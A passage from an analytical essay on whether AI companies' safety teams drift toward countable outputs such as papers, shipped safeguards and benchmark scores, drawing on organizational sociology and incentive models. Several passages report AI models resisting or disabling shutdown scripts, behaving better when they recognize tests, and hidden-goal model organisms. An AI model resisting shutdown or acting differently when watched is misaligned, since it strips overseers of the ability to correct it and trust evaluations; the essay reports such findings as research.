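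US data fit the theory. The agency that collects the reports levied $0.1 million in fines in 2002 and $35 million in 2004, and banks' reports grew steeply, while money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. The agency complained of "defensive filing". But these national trends show only a correlation, and prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer cases. Takáts also relied on estimates that the volume of laundering was roughly stable, which nobody can measure well. According to Gao et al. (2022), the number of reports kept growing, from about 840,000 in 2014 to over 1.1 million in 2019, but the increase could reflect more vigilance just as easily as more defensive filing.

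Evidence from Italy, from a study with a stronger design, points the other way. In *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) compared banks' reporting before and after inspections by the authorities, using other banks to account for general trends. Inspected banks filed more reports, and the increase wasn't confined to poor reports. Perhaps inspections do less damage than fines because an inspector can check whether a bank's reports are any good, but the study doesn't test this explanation. Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022) still describe useless reporting as a crucial problem for these systems.

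The comparison with safety teams is imperfect. A bank exists to make money, so over-reporting hardly displaces its main goal, though it may displace the goal of the staff who look for laundering. A false alarm also costs a bank very little, whereas an AI company can lose a lot of money by delaying a launch over one. A safety team might therefore warn too much in documents, where a warning costs the company little, and too little when a warning would stop a launch.

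### A charity that reached its goal

David Sills's *The Volunteers* (1957) is about the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, an American charity founded in 1938 to fight polio. It raised money through the March of Dimes, helped patients and paid for research, including Jonas Salk's work on a vaccine. The vaccine proved effective in 1955, and polio soon became rare in the United States. The foundation stayed open and took up birth defects and other conditions in 1958, the year after Sills's book came out.

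The foundation changed its goal openly after largely achieving the old one. Sociologists call this goal succession, to distinguish it from displacement, though Michels might have seen it as an organization preserving itself for its own sake, and he may have been right. For almost two decades before the change, the foundation had run a huge fundraising operation whose success was easy to count. It still put the money into fighting polio, so a strong interest in raising money evidently didn't stop it from pursuing its mission.

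The foundation's goal was tangible, however. The United States had about 58,000 polio cases in 1952 and fewer than 6,000 in 1957, so everyone could see whether there was progress against the disease. The foundation's history is a good reason to doubt that organizations always drift, but it is weak evidence about organizations with intangible goals, such as safety teams, which will never have so clear a measure of progress.

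### How the cases were chosen

Sociologists often cite Clark and Scott because both studied organizations where goal displacement occurred. This kind of selection can make displacement look more common than it is. Suppose that 20 of 100 organizations with intangible goals drift, and that sociologists write about 10 of those 20 but only 4 of the other 80. A reader who took these 14 studies as representative would think that 71% of such organizations drift, when the true figure is 20%.

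Studies that include every organization of a certain kind avoid much of this problem. Kelman and Friedman didn't choose hospitals because they had had scandals, and neither did Propper and colleagues, whose hospital analysis excluded only those with short waiting lists. But researchers don't choose which system to study at random. The English targets attracted attention because they were unusually harsh and critics expected gaming, and most organizations don't dismiss managers over a single set of figures.

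Bevan and Hood come closest to giving a rate of goal displacement. They found gaming in 7% to 33% of units, depending on the study. The true share could be higher because audits were patchy, or lower in organizations under less pressure. Gaming also differs from displacement, since a hospital can falsify its waiting times without giving patients worse care.

Another problem is that the large studies concern organizations with fairly tangible results, because those have data to analyze, while the evidence on intangible goals is mostly single cases. Better sampling of hospitals or schools wouldn't solve this, and nobody seems to have compared representative samples of both kinds of organization. The second premise is therefore well supported as a claim about what can happen, but much less so as a claim about what usually happens.

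### When displacement is more likely

The studies are more helpful on the conditions that encourage displacement, such as a lack of outside checks. Bevan and Hood found that nobody systematically audited the figures behind the star ratings, even though much of the data came from the trusts being rated. They noted that a suspicious observer could see this as deliberate, because evidence of gaming would have undermined the government's claims of success. An AI company that wants to launch a model has a similar reason not to scrutinize a reassuring safety test.

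Professional norms can help prevent gaming, but they may not last. In 2000, St George's, a London hospital trust, twice drew attention to bad results in its own heart and lung transplant program and suspended the work before the government stepped in. Bevan and Hood worry that people who report honestly will learn that it hurts them and start gaming like everyone else. Leaders matter too. *Bad Apples or Bad Orchards*, a study of test cheating in Georgia elementary schools, found that individual teachers' motives don't adequately explain large outbreaks, which tend to occur when people higher in the hierarchy decide to break the rules. A conscientious safety researcher may likewise have little influence if executives mainly want a passing result.

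The last column of the table is a judgment about safety teams in general, and individual companies will differ.

| Condition | Evidence from other organizations | Does it hold for safety teams? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intangible goal | Probably makes displacement more likely. Warner and Havens give the reasoning and Clark's adult schools fit it, but Blau saw similar behavior under a tangible goal. | Yes for the mission as a whole, but less so for filters against known misuse and for containment |
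| High stakes on a measure | Make people pursue the measure harder. Deming and colleagues found both good and bad effects on students. | Uncertain, because it depends on how companies decide pay and promotion |
| Outside checks | Probably make displacement less likely. Gara and colleagues found that inspected banks reported more, and not only low-quality cases. | Partly. Outsiders test some models, but a model test doesn't show which work the team neglected. |
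| Professional norms | Make it less likely if managers support them, as in Blau's cooperative section. | Probably, since many researchers joined because of the mission, but research norms also favor publishing papers |
| Dependence on a sponsor | Makes it more likely when money follows a count, as in Clark's schools, or sales, as in Scott's workshops. | Yes for dependence, since the company pays for the team and also profits from launches. Whether its money follows a count is uncertain. |

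## What AI companies reward in safety work

The management scholar Steven Kerr argued in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (1995, updating a 1975 article) that organizations often reward one kind of behavior while hoping for another. For example, society hopes that professors will teach well, but universities reward them almost entirely for research. Publications are easy to document and impress other universities, while good teaching brings at most a small prize, so a professor who neglects students to write papers is behaving sensibly. The third premise of the argument about safety teams is that AI companies similarly reward the countable outputs of safety work.

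One of Kerr's cases is an insurance company that wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately and measured accuracy by counting returned checks and letters of complaint. Customers complained when they got too little but often kept quiet when they got too much, so new employees soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" The annual raises in effect rewarded attendance more than accuracy. Outstanding employees got 5%, ordinary ones 4% and grossly negligent ones 3%, but anyone absent or late three times in six months lost the whole raise.

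Complaints about safety work may be just as lopsided. If a reviewer holds up a launch over a danger that turns out not to exist, the people waiting to launch will complain within days, but a real danger the reviewer misses may go unnoticed for years. A manager who judged reviewers by the complaints about them would end up with lenient reviewers.

Kerr blamed bad reward systems partly on managers' fondness for simple, objective standards. He thought such standards could work in predictable jobs but tended to cause goal displacement elsewhere. He also suspected some organizations of hypocrisy. A company that publicly hopes for caution but rewards fast launches may actually want fast launches. But Kerr's evidence consists mostly of examples in which rewards had gone wrong, so it can't show how often they do. He conceded that some people do good work that nobody rewards, and he called the organization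 in such cases a "fortunate bystander".

### A model of divided effort

A company can't solve the problem just by rewarding what it wants, because it may be unable to measure that. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines what an employer should do when some of an employee's tasks are hard to measure. It begins with the dispute over paying teachers for their students' test scores. Supporters expect such pay to make teachers work harder, while opponents expect teachers to drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and writing, which the tests don't cover. Both could be right, since a reward affects what people work on as well as how hard they work.

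A simplified version of the model shows how this might apply to a safety researcher. The researcher gives effort *m* to measured work, such as writing papers, and effort *u* to unmeasured work, such as looking for flaws in the company's tests. The company rewards measured work at rate *b*. It gives nothing for unmeasured work, but the researcher values that work for its own sake at rate *v*. The burden of the effort on the researcher is *m*²/2 + *u*²/2 + *cmu*. If *c* is positive, more of one kind of work makes the other kind more burdensome, for instance because both take time.

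The researcher chooses *m* and *u* to make *bm* + *vu* minus this cost as large as possible. At the best choice, a little more of either kind of work would cost exactly as much as it brought in, so *b* = *m* + *cu* and *v* = *u* + *cm*. Solving these two equations gives

*m* = (*b* − *cv*)/(1 − *c*²) and *u* = (*v* − *cb*)/(1 − *c*²).

Suppose that *v* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.5. The table shows what happens as the company raises the reward for measured work.

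| Reward for measured work (*b*) | Measured effort (*m*) | Unmeasured effort (*u*) | Total effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |

The researcher cares about the unmeasured work just as much in the last row as in the first, but no longer does any of it. Things look good to the manager, because measured output has risen and the researcher is working twice as hard.

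The result depends on *c*. If *c* were zero, the researcher would put 0.8 into unmeasured work whatever the reward for papers. If *c* were negative, the two kinds of work would help each other, and rewarding one would increase both. With *c* at −0.5, raising *b* from 0.4 to 1 increases unmeasured effort from about 1.3 to 1.7. This could happen, because someone who builds a benchmark may learn a lot about how benchmarks fail. But when a researcher has to divide the same months between two projects, *c* is probably positive.

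In the same model, if a unit of measured work is worth *p* to the company and a unit of unmeasured work is worth *q*, the best reward rate for measured work is *p* − *cq*, leaving aside the risk that a noisy measure imposes on the employee. With *c* at 0.5, a company that values unmeasured work twice as highly as measured work should offer no reward for measured work, even though that work is useful. Holmstrom and Milgrom go further and prove that a fixed wage is best when the unmeasured task is essential and effort can move freely between tasks. People do some work without a bonus and will divide it as their employer asks, but any bonus draws all their effort to the measured task.

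One objection to the third premise is that a company that understood Holmstrom and Milgrom would avoid rewarding work just because it is easy to count, as Kerr's managers do. Some employers do seem to avoid this. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of sales, whereas managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit reward for sales or profit. They suggest that chains withhold such rewards so that managers don't neglect the long-term value of the business, which is hard to measure. However, a chain will eventually find out if its restaurants decline, while an AI company may never find out that it rewarded the wrong safety work.

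The model leaves out a lot. AI companies aren't known to pay researchers by the paper, so *b* has to stand for everything that measured work might bring, including promotion, compute and the respect of colleagues. The model also holds *v* fixed, whereas Merton thought that people's devotion shifts from the purpose to the rules. And it doesn't distinguish useful unmeasured work from useless unmeasured work, though a researcher can easily spend a year on the second kind.

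### Hiring people who can get things done

The public evidence on what companies look for in safety staff is mostly about hiring, and some of it suggests less demand for people focused on writing papers. Rohin Shah, who heads the AGI Safety and Alignment Team at Google DeepMind, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in December 2025 that over the past year or two his team had come to need more people who want to "do the obvious thing and land it", and fewer who want to find the ideal solution and "write a cool research paper about it". "Land" here means get it into the product.

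Shah explains that the team already has plenty of ideas. Gemini, Google's main AI model, has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, such as following instructions, running fast and speaking several languages. A change that makes it safer can unexpectedly make it worse at something else, so most of the difficulty is in adding the change without breaking anything. Shah still wants people with research skills, partly because someone who installs a safeguard also has to test it without tailoring the safeguard to the test.

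This could be a shift from one countable output, papers, to another, shipped mitigations. But it also makes sense as a way to pursue the mission, since a safeguard protects Gemini's users only if it gets into Gemini. Shah thinks that fairly ordinary research, aimed at problems as they come into view, will probably prevent catastrophic misbehavior by AI. In *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, a transcript of the same interview, he says the team usually plans between three months and five years ahead. Someone with these beliefs would hire people who can ship safeguards even if the company didn't reward shipping them. The same hiring policy would be more worrying to someone who expects the main danger to come from models very unlike today's.

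Managers also have to judge the quality of work that they may not fully understand. In *rohinmshah's Shortform*, Shah writes that one risk of hiring is choosing someone whose work looks good only because "you are bad at evaluating it". The same could happen in a promotion decision, though it is at least easy to see who finished something.

According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI began around 2022 to restrict what their staff could publish, as they turned their research into products. Communications staff can obstruct even careful work if it might frighten the public or help a competitor, so writing more papers isn't always good for a researcher's career. This counts against a simple version of the third premise, but it isn't very reassuring, because a paper that reveals a serious danger is also likely to frighten people.

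### Compute and headcount

Besides raising pay, a company can reward a safety team with more staff or more compute, the processing power needed to run experiments on large models. The best-known case is OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was supposed to work out by mid-2027 how to align AI systems much smarter than humans. Jan Leike led the team with Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said that OpenAI was committing 20% of the compute it had secured so far to this effort.

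At first sight, this is evidence against the third premise. The team was new, so OpenAI can't have been rewarding it for a long list of papers. Reserving compute is also a sensible way to protect work that is hard to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that an employer can encourage such work by restricting the activities that compete with it, and compute reserved for the safety team can't be used to train the next product.

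But the pledge may have sounded larger than it was, because it covered a share of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023 and none of what it acquired later. If OpenAI's total had then grown tenfold, the pledged amount would have been 2% of the new total. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, and Leike, who resigned that month, wrote that it had sometimes struggled to get compute. These events don't show that more papers or higher benchmark scores would have helped the team.

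A company might also give compute and staff to the safety projects that lead to popular announcements, and relabel other popular work as safety. It could turn down useful safeguards because they would be unpopular, and its safety staff might keep quiet about their real worries in case a colleague leaked them. These fears are reasonable, but outsiders can't easily test them because companies don't publish how they divide compute among safety projects. A company that mainly wanted goodwill could also win it more easily by working on a cure for cancer than by researching how to align AI.

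A company might give a safety team plenty of compute if the team doesn't delay launches, yet resist a team that uses far less but does delay them. If a safety team uses 5% of the company's compute, the people building the next model will complain, but they can still launch on time. A month's delay may let a competitor launch first. Favoring teams that don't cause delays can benefit both sides, since 5% of a large company's compute supports a lot of research, but it also favors safety work that never requires anyone to wait.

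Shah describes a related scarcity. He told Wiblin that Google DeepMind could do many things to improve Gemini's safety, but only a few at a time because each takes so long. He advises people who want to influence an AI company to treat it as apathetic, and to explain exactly what it needs to do and why this won't harm anything else it cares about. That is probably good advice. But if safety staff inside the company face the same pressures, even those who care only about the mission have a reason to choose small, well-defined, testable changes. A vague worry about a future model is much harder to present this way, however important it is.

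Companies also have a reason to favor safety research that makes their models more capable. For example, a method that gets a model to follow instructions more reliably may prevent some accidents, and customers will pay for it. If companies mainly reward such research, safety teams could drift toward whatever helps the product, whether or not it can be counted. They would then resemble Scott's workshops for the blind, which kept their fastest workers because they needed to sell brooms. A team like this would have drifted from its mission, but because of commercial pressure rather than the pull toward countable work that the argument predicts.

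### Equity and commercial interest

Many employees of AI companies own equity, which can make caution expensive for them, although it gives them no direct reason to write another paper or improve a benchmark score. For example, if a researcher has $3 million in equity and delaying a launch would lower the company's value by 1% (both figures are invented), persuading the company to wait would cost the researcher $30,000.

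The same stake also gives the researcher a financial reason to prevent disasters. In this example, the researcher breaks even on the delay if it removes a 2% chance of an accident that would halve the company's value. So equity rewards safety work when the danger would hurt the company and the researcher has some idea of how likely it is. It adds little reason to worry about a catastrophe so severe that share prices would hardly matter.

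Companies have commercial reasons to prevent many of the harms that safety teams work on. A company whose model helped a terrorist carry out a biological attack could face lawsuits, new laws, and the loss of its reputation and customers. Some everyday harms get similar attention. According to Shah, Google DeepMind checks before every launch whether a model will help write suicide notes or incite violence, and it won't launch the model if the results are bad enough. In such cases, a company that rewards good safety scores may also be rewarding safety.

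A safety team can do a lot of good by looking for work that reduces risk and that the company has no strong reason to resist. This is one reason to doubt that safety teams exist mainly to reassure the public. But finding such work depends partly on the team's initiative, and a team that does whatever brings the most resources may end up doing little except work that reassures the public.

Companies have less commercial reason to prevent a harm that is distant or that nobody could trace to them. Filters against known misuse are therefore easier to justify to executives than research on how future models might deceive their developers. The effects of filters are also easier to measure. If safety teams move toward filters, it will be hard to tell whether measurability or commercial interest caused the shift.

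### People who join for the mission

Peter Clark and James Q. Wilson argued in *Incentive Systems* (1961) that organizations attract people with three kinds of incentive. Material incentives are money and things worth money. Solidary incentives, such as friendship and status, come from belonging to the group. Purposive incentives come from the organization's stated goals, as when someone joins a campaign to change a law. They expected organizations that rely on purposive incentives to have difficulty changing their goals, because their members joined to pursue those goals.

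AI companies use purposive incentives to recruit safety staff. *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, a recruiting post for Shah's team, explains why work there is "especially impactful". One reason it gives is that Google DeepMind is among the places most likely to develop AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do), so safeguards are especially important there. People who respond to this pitch presumably care about more than their salary.

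In the model, hiring such people raises *v*, the value a researcher places on unmeasured work. If *v* rises from 0.8 to 1.2 while *b* stays at 1, unmeasured effort more than doubles, from 0.4 to 0.93, and measured effort falls from 0.8 to 0.53. Careful recruitment could therefore offset much of the effect of rewarding countable output. This is probably the best reason to think that safety teams will drift less than Kerr's professors or insurance clerks.

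A purposive incentive, such as wanting to prevent catastrophe, can also draw people toward visible results and away from unmeasured work. People who join a company for that reason want to feel that they are making progress, and shipping a filter gives them that feeling much more readily than a year of inconclusive research does.

Companies don't always recruit for commitment to the mission, either. In 2023, Leike told AXRP that his team particularly wanted machine learning researchers and engineers who hadn't worked much on alignment before. He thought they could contribute a lot, and he may well have been right. Such recruits may come to care about the mission once they start, but if they don't, other rewards will matter more to them.

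Some of these other rewards come from outside the company. A safety researcher who might want to change jobs is in a similar position to Kerr's professors. Other companies can read a published paper but not a confidential memo that persuaded executives to fix a test. Papers may therefore be worth writing even if the researcher's own employer ignores them.

### What is missing from the public record

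Very little is public about how AI companies review the performance of safety staff. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't appear to publish their criteria for these employees' promotions, raises and equity grants. They also don't seem to have released data showing whether people with more papers or shipped mitigations advance faster. Interviews and job postings are weak evidence of what companies reward, since a manager can sincerely want one thing while the company rewards another.

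In *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, Shah makes clear that his opinions are his own. He recommends giving outside evaluators reasonable access to AI companies, partly because they wouldn't be subject to the same biases as the people who work there. These evaluators could look at promotions as well as models, although no company seems to have invited them to.

Kerr advised managers to start by finding out what their firms currently reward, and he expected most to be surprised. Until someone does this at an AI company, the third premise is a reasonable guess with uneven support. It is most plausible for shipped mitigations, which Google DeepMind now hires people to produce and which companies often have commercial reasons to want. It is less plausible for papers, which companies sometimes block and at least one important team now emphasizes less. Bad benchmark scores and failed reviews can stop a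 launch, but it is unclear whether good results help anyone's career.

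## Published papers as the working goal

Many safety researchers come from universities, where careers depend on papers, and some of them probably still think about what they could publish. A team whose working goal was papers would choose its projects for how publishable they were, and preventing catastrophe would become mainly a subject to write about. But papers also help prevent catastrophe, so a team may have good reasons to publish a lot.

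### What papers are good for

Publishing lets outsiders find mistakes. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside AI models, investigated why a model might disable a script that was about to shut it down. The team concluded that Gemini was merely confused about which instruction came first, since it always complied once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority. Palisade, an outside research group, then found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt (Nanda et al., 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Probably nobody would have checked this if the team had not published its explanation.

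Publishing a method also lets other companies use it to protect their own models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, began as a safety technique and also made chatbots more helpful.

Papers also attract staff, and a safety team needs good researchers. Zach Stein-Perlman, who collected the companies' safety papers in *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024*, thinks the value of a company's output mostly reflects whether good researchers want to work there, not how virtuous the company is. That is a reason not to treat a long list of papers as proof of good intentions.

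### How the count can part from the mission

Some useful safety work makes a poor paper. Checking every month that an old filter still works on the latest model is valuable, but after the first month there is usually nothing new to report.

The wish to publish can also affect how strictly researchers test their ideas. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, writes that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of whether someone has really explained part of a network, so researchers use weaker tests. Moving to stricter tests would advance the field, but the results would look no more impressive than the last paper's, so nobody wants to write that paper. Gao proposes that the field give more credit for rigor.

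A community can also form around a method, with its own software, workshops and reviewers. New papers then become easier to write and publish, whether or not the method makes any model safer. A paper can succeed even if its result is never applied to a model in use. Nanda and colleagues admit that interpretability researchers, themselves included, have a strong bias toward fancy techniques. In a product, every complication adds code and more places for bugs, and "if your thing is too complicated, no one will use it."

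### What companies have published

The most careful count of safety papers by topic is *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The count, now over two years old, covers 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and assigns each paper to the one topic that fits best.

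| Topic | What the research tries to do | Papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on human preferences, even where people struggle to judge the answers | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Explain a model's behavior from its internal workings | 19 |
| Robustness | Keep models reliable on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Test models for dangerous properties | 9 |
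| Power-seeking tendencies | Measure and reduce any tendency of models to acquire power | 3 |
| Honest AI | Get models to report their beliefs accurately | 3 |
| Safety by design | Build systems that are safe from the start, for instance with formal proofs | 2 |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous abilities from models | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Create simple examples of deception and other bad behavior to study | 1 |
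| Multi-agent safety | Reduce risks from interactions between AI systems | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Limit the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned | 0 |

Delaney and colleagues also asked how far research on each topic would improve a company's reputation, help it deal with regulation and make its models more useful. Work on human feedback offers companies a lot because it makes chatbots more helpful and less offensive. Within that topic, the researchers expected companies to prefer methods that were nearly ready to use over speculative ones. Work on power-seeking offers them less, since most of the danger lies in the future and customers may value a model less if it avoids acquiring power.

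They picked out three topics with few or no papers where they didn't expect companies' incentives to grow much: model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design. For example, a model organism that deceives people might give regulators a reason to act, so a company could prefer not to build one. But if the company tried hard to build one and failed, that would be reassuring.

If safety teams worked mainly to publish papers, we would expect them to favor the topics that were easiest to publish. The largest topic seems to result more from commercial interest, but interpretability fits the prediction better. According to Delaney and colleagues, customers hardly notice progress in interpretability, but it impresses the technical people companies want to hire, and publishing it causes few problems. A simpler explanation they suggest is that Anthropic, which wrote 12 of the interpretability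 papers, has always cared about the subject.

The counts are rough. In a comment on Stein-Perlman (2024), *IAPS*, the researcher Arthur Conmy said that the data missed about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability work. At most seven of the 19 interpretability papers could have been Google DeepMind's, so adding the missing work might raise the total to about 26, still fewer than for human feedback. Other topics may have similar gaps that nobody has checked.

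The mapping is also out of date. Anthropic's 2026 test of monitors, SLEIGHT-Bench, would belong in the category of controlling untrusted AIs, which had no papers. Model organisms have become a common tool, and Nanda and colleagues cite a study in which some researchers gave a model a hidden goal and others tried to discover what it was. So companies took up at least one topic that Delaney and colleagues had expected them to neglect.

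Newer counts measure other things. *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moore and colleagues, 2025) starts from 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025, a set that covers much more than the work of safety teams.

Lennart Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used an AI model to classify 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers by title, with data up to 2025. The share about safety rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. But the Anthropic figure apparently left out posts that appear only on its separate alignment blog, and Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to its main models. Critics also pointed out that companies publish little of their work on making models more capable, so the share of publications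 about safety is a poor measure of the share of effort spent on it.

### Google DeepMind's change of course

For years, the ambitious aim of mechanistic interpretability was to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up this aim. It would instead work on problems it considered critical to making AGI go well, and check its progress on proxy tasks. These are objective tests on today's models that are supposed to track progress toward something researchers can't test yet.

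The decision came partly from disappointment with sparse autoencoders, which the team had studied for much of 2024. A sparse autoencoder represents a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features that people can sometimes understand. The team measured how accurately the features reproduced the original activity and found designs that improved the accuracy. Perfect accuracy would have been very useful but seemed unrealistic, and nobody knew how a somewhat smaller error would help. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads the team, described the attitude as "this is a number and we can try to do better on this". He doesn't think he learned much in the first half of that year.

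The team learned more when it asked what the autoencoders could do. It had predicted that classifiers built on them would handle unfamiliar data better, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders were also poor at removing knowledge from models, though they were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's internal record of whether it has information about a given person or place. The team decided that this benefit didn't justify the effort the field was putting in, and moved to other work.

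Models had also become more interesting to study. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behavior fell to 0% because the model had become much better at recognizing tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted the difference between its internal activity on a prompt about being tested and on one about talking to a real user, the rate rose to about 8%. No sparse autoencoder did better than this simple method. A year earlier, there had been hardly any such behavior to study.

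Nanda and colleagues want their work to pay off within about ten years, and they give particular weight to the possibility that AGI arrives in two to five years. They let researchers follow their curiosity, but aim to check after two weeks whether an idea shows promise. If the researchers can't find a proxy task that confirms its promise, they should usually drop the idea.

Defenders of the older aim raised several objections. Gao argued that a fix nobody understands may stop working without warning, whereas understanding is more likely to carry over to future models. He also denied that ambitious work lacks feedback. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behavior using more than two dozen attention heads, which contain over 1,500 channels in all. Gao's group can now explain similarly complex behaviors with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though it does so in small models that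 it trains to be easy to understand. Gao accepts that the method can't scale to frontier models, but thinks lessons from small models could help researchers understand larger ones.

David Bau, who runs an academic interpretability lab, used Galileo as an example in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025). Glassmakers in Venice around 1600 were making spectacles, and merchants soon wanted telescopes for spotting ships. Galileo pointed his at the sky instead and found the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that Galileo had been working on the big questions of astronomy for years and wasn't just looking around. Bau agreed and revised the essay. The objection weakens the example as a defense of research without a goal, but not as a defense of research without a quick payoff.

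In the comments on the announcement, Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance how their theories would change the world. He also suspected that pragmatic work might drift toward producing evidence that persuades politicians and company leaders, instead of making models safer. Rohin Shah replied that nearly all progress comes from incremental approaches. They don't seem to have settled the matter, and it is hard to see what evidence could settle it soon.

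In one way, the announcement looks like a good example of a team resisting displacement. The team noticed that it had been improving a number without knowing why the number mattered, said so publicly, and gave up a method with a large community around it. It advises researchers to ask whether success on a proxy task would convince them that they had made progress. It also warns that a lie detector could pass a test by catching only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now, and still miss strategic deception. A team that cared mainly about papers would have found it easier to keep writing about sparse autoencoders.

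But the team has also moved toward what it can measure. When a problem doesn't yet have a good proxy task, the team usually recommends waiting until models improve. One of its examples is detecting deception in models that reason in vectors instead of words. The team calls this extremely important but finds it hard to study productively, because it doesn't know what such models will look like. Waiting may be sensible, since work on the wrong kind of model could be wasted, but a team that chose its problems by how measurable they were would also wait.

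Suppose two weeks of work produces a useful result 30% of the time on a problem with a good proxy task and 10% of the time on a problem without one (both figures are invented). In half a year, or 13 such periods, a researcher can expect about four results on the first kind of problem or one on the second. The second kind is the better choice only if each of its results is worth more than three times as much. It might be, but nobody can measure a result's worth, while anyone can count results. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes a related complaint, that the work that survives will be whatever beat a simpler method on a task, whether or not anyone understood the model better.

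The Sonnet 4.5 result shows that proxy tasks aren't always the best guide. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found it by asking what would happen if they made the model think it was in ordinary use. Lindsey likes objective tasks as a final check but is wary of focusing on them during research. Nanda and colleagues think this works for his team because it has excellent judgment and early access to new models, which most researchers lack.

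When asked whether it was trying to prove itself useful to Google, the team said that it has a lot of autonomy and that people outside the companies had argued for the same approach. There is no reason to doubt that the team is sincere, but people whose goal has drifted usually are, so a better test will be whether the team returns to its postponed problems when it becomes able to study them.

### Limits on publishing

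A safety team can't easily make published papers its goal if its employer won't let it publish. Delaney and colleagues list several reasons a company might refuse. A paper on defending a model can help attackers, a method that makes models safer may also help a competitor make more capable ones, and writing a paper takes time. They think research on robustness is especially likely to stay unpublished.

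There is little first-hand evidence on how strict the companies are now. Finke writes that safety researchers he knows at Google DeepMind say it has become harder to get permission to publish, but this is hearsay from one person's acquaintances. A commenter on his post said that many companies are still good about publishing commercially useful safety work. If so, the limits discourage papers in some fields and hardly affect others. They could even make displacement worse if researchers who want to publish avoid the dangerous subjects where the company is most likely to refuse permission.

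### When papers become cheap

AI has made papers much easier to write. Monthly submissions to arXiv, the preprint server where AI researchers post most of their papers, doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again to 40,363 in just two years (Boboris, 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*). Submissions to its AI category grew more than sixfold in those two years (Avasthi, 2026).

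In October 2026, arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month as a stopgap. Gault (2026) reports that its moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more authors splitting one study into several articles. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Avasthi objects that the limit makes the pace of science depend on how much time volunteer moderators can spare.

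The cap will hardly affect safety teams, because ten researchers who each submitted two papers a month could still post 240 a year, and companies can publish on their own websites. The falling value of a paper matters more. If an AI model can draft one in a day, a manager who sees six papers on a performance review learns much less than before about what the researcher did that year, so a sensible manager will stop counting papers.

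Managers may take a while to adjust, however. Until they do, papers that take little effort to produce make it easier to look productive. In the model of divided effort, this has much the same effect as a bigger reward for measured work. Over a few years, though, researchers will probably get more credit for one well-known result than for a long list of papers.

### Which teams might work for papers

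Publishing papers is unlikely to become the working goal of most safety teams at frontier companies. Teams that build filters or test models before a launch have deadlines that don't depend on publishing, and much of what they learn is too sensitive to publish. Their managers would also notice quickly if they stopped doing their other work.

The risk is greater for a team that does basic research, is free to publish it and has little contact with the product, especially if its members expect to look for jobs elsewhere. Interpretability teams are the clearest example, and teams that study how future models might misbehave may be another. Even for these teams, complete displacement is probably less likely than not. A milder version is quite likely, in which the team still cares about preventing catastrophe but, of the projects that might help, keeps choosing the ones that will make a good paper.

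Google DeepMind's team seems to have recognized a similar problem in its own field and switched to a set of scored tasks. It may find it just as hard to keep those tasks from becoming goals in themselves.

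## Benchmark scores as the working goal

A benchmark score is a more tempting substitute for the mission than a paper is, because it is designed to measure safety. If a team halves a model's rate of deception in a test, the model seems more honest, and the improvement fits in one line of the system card. But the rate can fall for reasons that have little to do with danger. The new model may be more capable, its developer may have trained it on similar cases, or it may have detected that it was being tested.

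Researchers have found all of these effects in experiments, so the fourth premise (that an output can rise while risk doesn't fall) is well supported for benchmark scores. It is harder to tell whether safety teams have come to treat higher scores as their goal.

### Scores that follow general ability

Large models trained on a lot of data do well at nearly everything, including some tests of safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely safety scores follow general ability. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 ability tests, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put all the results on the same scale. They then found the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of the 12 results that varied most from model to model. It accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used each model's value on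 it as its capabilities score.

Next, they ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings matched. This rank correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. All the safety benchmarks are scored so that higher means safer.

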